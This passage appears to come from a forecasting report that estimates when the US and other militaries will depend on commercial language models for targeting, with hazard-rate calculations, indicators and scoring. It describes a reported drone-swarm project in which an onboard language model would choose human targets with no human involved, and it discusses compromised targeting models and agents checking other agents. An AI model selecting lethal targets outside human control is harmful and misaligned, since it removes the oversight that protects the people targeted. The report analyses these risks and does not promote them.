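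Language models would be more useful in a headquarters. Ukraine's Delta system shows commanders a shared map of the battlefield. In late 2024 the defence ministry said that software connected to Delta was spotting up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone video, but that software is also computer vision. Staff probably use language models to summarise intercepts or reports from the front, but there is little public evidence of how much their targeting relies on them. A Ukrainian air force officer said in April 2026 that Russia was using AI to plan drone flights, according to Recorded Future. It is unclear from the account what kind of AI this was, and a conventional route-planning program could plan the flights.

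One Russian project combined the two technologies. Anthropic describes a group of probable freelancers who used Claude to write code for a drone swarm. Each drone was designed to carry a small language model that would decide whether to attack, observe or return, and could choose targets, including people, with no human involved, which would be level 5. Anthropic found that the group had tested the system in simulation and on development hardware, but found no combat use, and concluded that the group was not a Russian state body. The case justifies a slightly higher probability of a language model at level 5, mainly because it shows that a model small enough for a drone could take part in the decision.

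For language models, Ukraine is probably at level 1 or 2 and Russia at level 1. Either country may already be at level 5 for vision models. Forecasters who combine the two technologies would conclude that both countries are much closer to depending on commercial language models than the evidence supports.

### Britain and NATO

NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations. It announced the purchase in April and listed large language models among the system's applications. NATO said the process took six months from setting out the requirement. The purchase is much better evidence of availability than a Chinese tender, because the buyer, the product and the general type of AI are all public.

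It is still poor evidence of dependence. NATO hasn't fought a large air campaign since Libya in 2011, and member states usually supply the aircraft and keep a say over what those aircraft may attack. The alliance's announcements don't show whether a national officer would check a target from scratch after a NATO analyst had prepared it with a language model, or accept it on trust because it came from NATO.

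In its 2025 defence review, Britain promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. In September 2025 the government announced a partnership with Palantir that included military planning and targeting. British officers at NATO headquarters can use the alliance's Maven system, but the role of language models in Britain's own strike decisions is less clear.

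The stated British and NATO rules would not prevent level 3. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and NATO's 2021 principles call for human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off. Neither sets a minimum for review or requires staff to practise without the model. RUSI points out that such standards focus on human judgement and don't require strict human control over every action.

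RUSI also wants Europeans to examine their reliance on American technology companies. For Maven, that means asking who chooses the language model. The Pentagon replaced Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic. If allies' copies of Maven also switched models, their analysts would have to learn the new model's faults because of a dispute that did not involve their governments. A parliamentary question about which model NATO's version runs, and who can change it, would be more useful than another count of users.

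The judgements below are for late 2026 and cover commercial foundation models, including open-weight ones. The Chinese and Russian entries are the least certain.

| Country or group | Level reached | Best available indicator | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1, with 2 in trials | Repeat orders and support contracts for command software | Free downloads and classified purchases |
| Israel | 2, possibly 3 in some units | Companies' usage records and officers' testimony | Models on the army's own servers |
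| Ukraine | 1 or 2 | Officials' and developers' accounts of Delta | What staff check before a strike |
| Russia | 1 | Captured drones | Software in headquarters |
| Britain | 1 or 2 | Contracts and answers to Parliament | National targeting on classified networks |
| NATO | 1 or 2 | Announcements and exercises with Maven | Decisions that member states make themselves |
| Iran and armed groups | 1 | AI companies' threat reports | Open-weight models |

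### Whether a less restrained rival will get there first

The United States has few restraints at level 3. The Pentagon demands "any lawful use", its weapons directive doesn't cover ranking software, and no published rule stops an officer from relying on a summary. The November statements by Washington and Beijing on human control added no restraints at this level. American officials and companies often argue that if the United States holds back, a rival with fewer scruples will hand lethal decisions to AI first. That argument has a weakness at level 3, because a rival gains little by ignoring restraints that the United States doesn't have.

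The United States probably has a data advantage over China. Lorber's summary of the Pentagon's strategy lists decades of operational data among the American advantages. A developer could use old strike files and damage assessments to find where a model's target summaries go wrong, and the PLA has far fewer of them. Russia and Ukraine have plenty of recent combat data, though the publicly known part is mostly drone video, which suits vision models better. The PLA has plenty of public data for tasks such as tracking ships, and its requests show a strong interest in maritime surveillance.

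Computing power is a smaller obstacle than the debate over chip exports might suggest. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed chips between 2023 and 2026, but their records don't show how many of these chips the PLA uses. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, but running an existing one on a day's target files takes few. Export controls could therefore delay China's next models while leaving a PLA headquarters with enough computing power to depend on the current ones.

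China's command culture could make it more or less likely to rely on AI models in decisions to kill. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA may want decision software partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. A commander who shares that distrust might prefer the model's ranking to a subordinate's, and an officer who fears blame might follow the model because nobody can punish software. But leaders who distrust their officers may also require them to get approval before acting on a model's advice, which would remove much of the gain in speed. The PLA authors who support DeepSeek also call for testing and human oversight, so they are not simply less cautious than their American counterparts.

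The argument is stronger for levels 4 and 5, where Russia has reportedly already used drones that attack without an operator. But those drones use vision models, so their use doesn't show that Russia will be first to depend on a commercial language model.

On present evidence, the United States is the country most likely to reach level 3 first, if it hasn't already. American staffs have used these models in a large air campaign, while the PLA has had no comparable war in which to come to depend on them. The American lead may be partly an illusion, however, because American use is by far the easiest to see. Israel looks more likely than China to have reached level 3 first, since it is an American ally with recent combat experience and access to the same companies' models. A war over Taiwan could change that within months by giving Chinese staffs thousands of targets to process. Outsiders might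 not learn for years which of those targets a language model had chosen.

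## Combining the evidence into dated probabilities

It may be years before anyone can prove which strikes depended on a commercial model, so a forecast for the United States needs to give both the probability that an event happens and the probability that a question about it resolves YES. The worked example below gives both for levels 3, 4 and 5 at the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030. It uses the wording of the three draft questions, including "any combatant command" for level 3, and allows three years after each date for evidence to become public. Most of the inputs are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

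### Step 1: Where Central Command stands now

The earlier estimate gave a 40 percent chance that Central Command already depends on language models to keep up its pace. The seven past waits suggested about 14 percent. The first figure uses evidence about this command and these models, so it gets twice the weight here:

> (2 × 40% + 14%) / 3 = 31%

The level 3 question also covers dependence for judgement, for which the earlier estimate was 20 percent. If half of that overlaps with dependence for pace, the other half adds 10 points, bringing the total to 41 percent, rounded to 40. The old figure for pace alone was coincidentally also 40 percent, but the new figure covers both pace and judgement. Other commands strike far fewer targets, so they add too little to need a separate estimate.

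### Step 2: A yearly hazard

If no command has reached level 3 yet, the forecast needs a *hazard rate*, which measures how likely the event is in the next period given that it hasn't happened so far. With a constant yearly hazard, the chance of the event within a number of years is:

> P = 1 − exp(−hazard × years)

A hazard of 0.25 a year gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53 percent, that the event happens within three years. Multiplying 25 percent by three would give 75 percent, which is too high because it also counts repeat events after the first.

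The forecast starts from past waits, which had a median of seven years, equivalent to a constant hazard of about 0.10 a year. The Maven Smart System, the closest precedent, took about three years, and a median of three years corresponds to a hazard of 0.23. The forecast uses 0.16, roughly halfway between the two rates, which gives a 27 percent probability over two years.

Assuming a constant hazard makes the probability approach 100 percent over time, but some systems never become indispensable. The figures for 2030 are therefore more likely to be too high than those for 2027.

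### Step 3: Budgets and doctrine, counted once

Maven's permanent funding had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the 2026 doctrine and directives had at most 1.1. Different officials made these decisions for different reasons, so it is reasonable to multiply the two ratios, which gives 1.32. The odds for a 27 percent chance are 0.38. Multiplying them by 1.32 gives 0.50, or a 33 percent chance over two years, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.20 a year.

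The ratio of 1.2 has to account for all the evidence of the decision to keep Maven. Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered it in March, the April budget request included money for it, and in September *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) mentioned the order again. A forecaster who applied 1.2 separately to the order, the budget request and the article would count one decision three times and get 42 percent instead of 33. The forecaster can check for this by asking whether each signal would have surprised someone who already knew about the others, and the budget request would not have.

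The one new fact in Harper's article comes from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, who said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by late September. If the user base had kept doubling every six months, it would have been near 127,000 by then, so growth may have slowed and the extrapolated 160,000 for November is probably too high. Neither the reported figures nor the extrapolation should change the forecast.

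### Step 4: Levels 4 and 5

No language model is known to have started a strike, so forecasters have no reference class for such an event. Splitting the event into stages makes their guesses visible and may make them slightly better. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI forecasters break questions into subquestions, and their average error score fell from 0.141 to 0.132.

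For level 4 by the end of 2028, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the Pentagon builds and tests a system in which a commercial model can send the order to fire. If it does, there is a 35 percent chance that officials approve the system or waive the review. If they do, there is a 35 percent chance that the system kills someone in a strike that nobody approved individually or canceled.

> 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.049, or about 5%

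The April doctrine's phrase about AI that "initiates actions" has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability to 9.5 percent. The "any lawful use" order and the new Autonomous Warfare Command get no separate ratios because they are already part of why the first stage's probability is as high as 40 percent.

A constant hazard would be wrong here because approval takes time. If the hazard is 0.03 in 2027 and 0.07 in each later year, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 by the end of 2028, which also gives a probability of 9.5 percent, and 0.24 by the end of 2030.

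For level 5, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an American weapon that chooses its own targets kills someone by the end of 2028. If that happens, the chance that a commercial foundation model chose the target and started the attack is perhaps 10 percent, because a small vision model is cheaper and faster. The combined chance is therefore 3 percent, which fits hazards of 0.01 in 2027, 0.02 in 2028 and 0.03 in each of the next two years. Metaculus's median of 2031 for any G20 country and any kind of AI is compatible with this estimate, because level 5 covers only the United States and a type of model that few such weapons need.

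### Step 5: What could slow or speed the trend

The hazards so far assume that nothing dramatic happens. The next table lists events that would change them. All the numbers in it are judgements. "×0.7" means the hazard falls to 70 percent of its former value.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance | Level 3 hazard | Level 4 and 5 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators trace a catastrophic error to a model | 10% | ×0.7 | ×0.3 |
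| A statute requires real checks or individual approval | 10% | ×0.7 | ×0.4 |
| A court or a refusal removes one vendor | 30% | ×1 | ×0.9 |
| Agents prove unreliable or misbehave in military use | 40% | ×0.9 | ×0.6 |
| An adversary compromises a targeting model or its data | 10% | ×0.7 | ×0.5 |
| An enemy jams command networks in a war | 10% | ×0.8 | ×1 |
| A new air campaign on the scale of the one against Iran | 20% | ×2 | ×2 |
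| Much larger numbers of drones | 60% | ×1 | ×1.1 |
| Clearly better models in the targeting software | 80% | ×1.25 | ×1.25 |

Multiplying each event's effect by its probability and adding the results raises the level 3 hazard by 25 percent, from 0.20 to 0.25. The hazards for levels 4 and 5 would rise by 9 percent, which is too small to matter given the guesses in step 4, so they stay unchanged. This method ignores interactions between events, such as a war making a catastrophic error more likely.

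The Army kept Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft, and Central Command kept Maven after Minab, so even a catastrophic error lowers the level 3 hazard by less than a third. Such an error would matter more at levels 4 and 5, where an official has to sign an approval and might be reluctant to do so afterward.

The Senate committee's defence bill is weaker than it sounds. According to Arms Control Today, it would require autonomous and AI-enabled systems to let operators supervise and stop them, to fall back to manual control and to keep records of how they selected targets. A level 4 system that gives an officer 30 seconds to cancel could meet all of these requirements. The bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the operational test office that would have to check the systems. *Important Asia Provisions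 in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee.

Congress can also slow a program without meaning to restrain it. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports an official's complaint that Congress was holding up Project Maven's move to new owners. The delay evidently didn't keep the software out of operations, because the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven that same year to find Russian targets for Ukraine.

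Two courts ruled in opposite ways on Anthropic's designation, but Maven had other language models regardless of the outcome. One supplier's refusal would delay level 3 only if most of the others also refused, which looks very unlikely while they compete for the same contracts.

**Unreliable agents.** Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concern about the power and governance of software agents. There are no public tests of agents in a targeting headquarters, but Bosse and colleagues had agents do a civilian task that resembles one part of the job, searching the web to decide whether forecast events had happened. An expert checked their answers to 100 questions by hand and found four errors. The agents typically erred by trusting a search snippet without checking whether the source was acceptable. An agent that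 trusted an old database entry on the warehouse in the same way would pass the error on, as a careless analyst would.

Their experiment also shows a problem with using one agent to check another. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions, while a copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on about 100. Identical copies therefore repeat some of each other's mistakes. If a command replaced its human reviewer with a second copy of the model, the two approvals would be less independent than they appeared. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but this problem should remain in them and in later models.

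Poor reliability slows adoption only if somebody notices and cares. Kane and Chaudhry argue that fitting evaluation into the Pentagon's 30-day limit for adopting new models will backfire, because operators bypass tools whose failures nobody has identified. The January strategy, however, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Because these views conflict, the adjustment at level 3 is a mild ×0.9. At level 4, one agent firing on the wrong truck during a test could delay approval by a year.

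**Compromised models and jammed networks.** An adversary who altered a model's summaries could make a command switch off its language tools for weeks. That would slow the growth of dependence on them and give outsiders the best removal test they could get. Jamming would cut a headquarters off from its models and give staff a reason to practise without them. It would also stop a level 4 order from reaching the weapon, but strengthen the case for moving the decision onto the weapon itself, which is level 5. The table treats those two effects as cancelling out.

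The United States has begun about four air campaigns of comparable scale since 1991 (Iraq twice, Serbia and Iran). That rate of 0.11 a year implies about a 20 percent chance of another within two years. A new campaign would give military staffs thousands of targets to prepare and little time to do it by hand.

The number of drones depends on money that Congress hasn't finished approving. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the annual bill gives the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group an additional $3 billion, which is more dependable than the one-time money the Pentagon requested for the group but far smaller. Approved money can also sit unused. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier one-time package, the government had committed only half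 of it. More drones would do little for language models anyway, so the multiplier is ×1.1.

Models will almost certainly improve, which brings level 3 sooner because reviewers check a reliable tool less often. A shortage of secure computing power may hold back versions tuned for military work. Mazol told Harper's outlet that the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data, and called computing one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges.

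### Step 6: From the event to a resolved question

For level 3, the chance by a given date is the 40 percent from step 1, plus the remaining 60 percent multiplied by the chance from the hazard. For the end of 2028:

> 0.40 + 0.60 × (1 − exp(−0.25 × 2)) = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.39 = 64%

The earlier estimate was a 5 percent chance each year that proof of dependence would become public. If dependence already exists, proof could emerge at any time until the end of 2031, but a 2028 start would leave less time. Averaged over both cases, the chance of proof by the deadline is about 21 percent. Multiplying this by 64 percent gives 13 percent.

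Levels 4 and 5 would be specific acts by specific software, so they get the 20 percent yearly rate for tasks. That rate gives a probability of 54 percent by the deadlines for 2027 and 2028 and 63 percent by the deadline for 2030.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 happens | 53% | 64% | 78% |
| Level 3 question resolves YES | 10% | 13% | 21% |
| Level 4 happens | 3% | 10% | 21% |
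| Level 4 question resolves YES | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Level 5 happens | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Level 5 question resolves YES | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

So the most likely outcome for level 3 is that it happens by the end of 2028 and the question still resolves NO.

New reporting rules could raise the detection rates. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a guide to the AI provisions in the annual defence authorisation acts, describes two that matter for levels 4 and 5. The Pentagon must send congressional committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving its autonomous weapons directive, and it must send them yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Neither has to be published, though an unclassified notice is easier to obtain than a classified one. Neither would cover software that the Pentagon doesn't class as part of a weapon.

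For level 3, the Senate text's records of target selection would help most, because an auditor could read them. The House Armed Services Committee's bill has a section on an AI incident reporting program. But openness may be declining. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November, experts urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish more of the information it used to supply under its old name. The detection rates therefore stay unchanged until Congress passes a final text.

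### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The last column shows the result for the end of 2028 and refers to the event itself unless otherwise noted.

| Input | Value | Evidence or judgement | Range tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 already reached | 40% | Judgement, from disputed testimony and past waits | 14% to 60% | 48% to 76% |
| Starting hazard, level 3 | 0.16 | Evidence on the waits, judgement on their weight | 0.10 to 0.23 | 56% to 71% |
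| Budgets and doctrine, level 3 | ×1.32 | Documented decisions, judged ratios | ×1 to ×1.74 | 60% to 68% |
| Slowing and speeding events, level 3 | ×1.25 | Judgement, except the count of past wars | ×0.75 to ×1.75 | 56% to 70% |
| Yearly detection, level 3 | 5% | Judgement; no documented case | 1% to 15% | YES: 3% to 34% |
| Three stages, level 4 | 40%, 35%, 35% | Judgement | Each halved, or raised by half | 1% to 28% |
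| April doctrine, level 4 | ×2 | Documented phrase, judged ratio | ×1 to ×3 | 5% to 14% |
| Two stages, level 5 | 30%, 10% | Judgement | Each halved, or raised by half | 1% to 7% |
| Yearly detection, levels 4 and 5 | 20% | Judgement | 10% to 40% | Level 4 YES: 3% to 8% |

For level 3, the chance of the event depends most on the present position, and the chance of a YES resolution on the detection rate. Both concern what is already happening inside one headquarters, so a forecaster with a spare week would do better to look for a former Central Command analyst willing to talk than to refine the hazard rate.

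The level 4 range is wide because it comes from multiplying three guesses, and someone who is optimistic about one stage is often optimistic about all three. The 10 percent is best read as "unlikely, but not remote".

### Indicators and thresholds

Fixing these thresholds in advance prevents a forecaster from deciding how impressive the news was after seeing it. The ratios compare worlds in which the event happens by the end of 2028 with worlds in which it doesn't.

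| Indicator and threshold | Ratio | Change for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A combatant command cuts at least a quarter of its targeting analysts and credits language tools | 4 | Level 3: 64% to 88% |
| A contract promises to restore the language tools on a targeting network within an hour, day or night | 3 | Level 3: 64% to 84% |
| With language tools off for at least a day, target approvals fall by more than half | 10 | Level 3: 64% to 95% |
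| In the same situation, they fall by less than a fifth | 0.4 | Level 3: 64% to 41% |
| Reviewers miss more than half of at least 50 planted errors | 6 | Level 3: 64% to 91% |
| Reviewers catch at least nine in ten of them | 0.6 | Level 3: 64% to 51% |
| Maven passes 200,000 users | 1.05 | Level 3: 64% to 65% |
| A new weapons directive lets an operator approve a whole class of targets in advance | 3 | Level 4: 10% to 24% |
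| It extends senior review to software that starts strikes | 0.6 | Level 4: 10% to 6% |
| A waiver notice describes a weapon that takes orders from a commercial language model | 6 | Level 4: 10% to 39% |

A one-day outage that halves approvals isn't quite proof, because the draft question asks about 30 days and staff may recover within a week. The planted-error results have little bearing on pace, so if reviewers do well on that test, the estimate falls only to 51 percent. If a new war starts, the forecaster doubles the hazard while it lasts instead of applying a ratio, which raises the probability of level 3 to about 70 percent if the war goes on for a year.

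### When to review the forecast

A review every three months is enough, with an extra one whenever an indicator crosses its threshold. Basumallik and colleagues list several dates on which Congress should receive something new:

| Date | What is due | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2026–27 | The final 2027 defence authorisation act | Rules on target-selection records and decision-support software |
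| 31 January 2027 | A steering committee's report on advanced AI | How it expects AI to affect operational commands |
| Spring 2027 | The next budget request | Analyst numbers, repair guarantees, older targeting tools |
| 1 June 2027 | A standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | Whether it tests what human reviewers catch |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of major AI systems | Any result for Maven's language tools |
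| Yearly until the end of 2029 | Reports on lethal autonomous weapons | Any commercial foundation model |

Several of these may be delayed or stay private. By the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the steering committee that must deliver the January report. The assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. Maven qualifies easily, but a new targeting tool with 40 users would be excluded even if those users approved every strike.

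A review should start again from step 1. If nothing new is learned before the end of 2027, the present position for level 3 rises from 40 percent to about 52 percent, because the passing year adds 13 points and the lack of new information subtracts only one. Treating that lack of information as proof that level 3 has not been reached would wrongly lower the forecast.

Treating a press release as proof that a system is in use causes the opposite error. In September an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil users couldn't build agents, but a July Navy photograph printed with Vincent's article shows a Pentagon team training sailors to build them. Perhaps access differed between users. Either way, a forecaster who recorded the photograph as "agents in use" rather than as a training session would have been wrong about at least one office.

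People also tend to change definitions once the answer matters. If the new weapons directive counts approval of a class of targets as human control, officials may argue that a level 4 strike was really level 2. If a scandal breaks, critics may describe every use of an AI summary as a decision by the machine. Forecasters should therefore save a dated copy of the question, including its definitions and thresholds. A forecaster who finds a flaw should open a new question and keep the old one open until its deadline under its original wording.

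### Scoring

The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If the level 3 question for 2028 resolves NO, the 13 percent forecast scores:

> (0.13 − 0)² = 0.017

A YES would score (0.13 − 1)², or 0.757. A forecaster who submitted 64 percent, the chance of the event, would score 0.41 on a NO, even if Central Command had been at level 3 all along. Forecasters can be scored only on the chance of a YES, because nobody will be able to check anything else. Void questions get no score. By Bosse and colleagues' figures, about 8 percent of Metaculus questions end up void, and the risk is probably higher for a question about what staff *would* have done without a model.

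One good score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the true chance of an event is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 will score better than one who says 60 by an average of only 0.01 per question, and luck affects the score on a single question by much more than that. It takes roughly 340 independent questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. The nine forecasts here are far too few, and they will tend to be right or wrong together.

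Shorter-term questions about the same inputs would give faster feedback. Examples are whether the Pentagon publishes a new weapons directive by 30 June 2027, whether the final defence act requires records of target selection, and whether Maven's contract ceiling rises again by the end of 2027. A forecaster who does badly on twenty such questions has good reason to distrust the likelihood ratios well before 2031.
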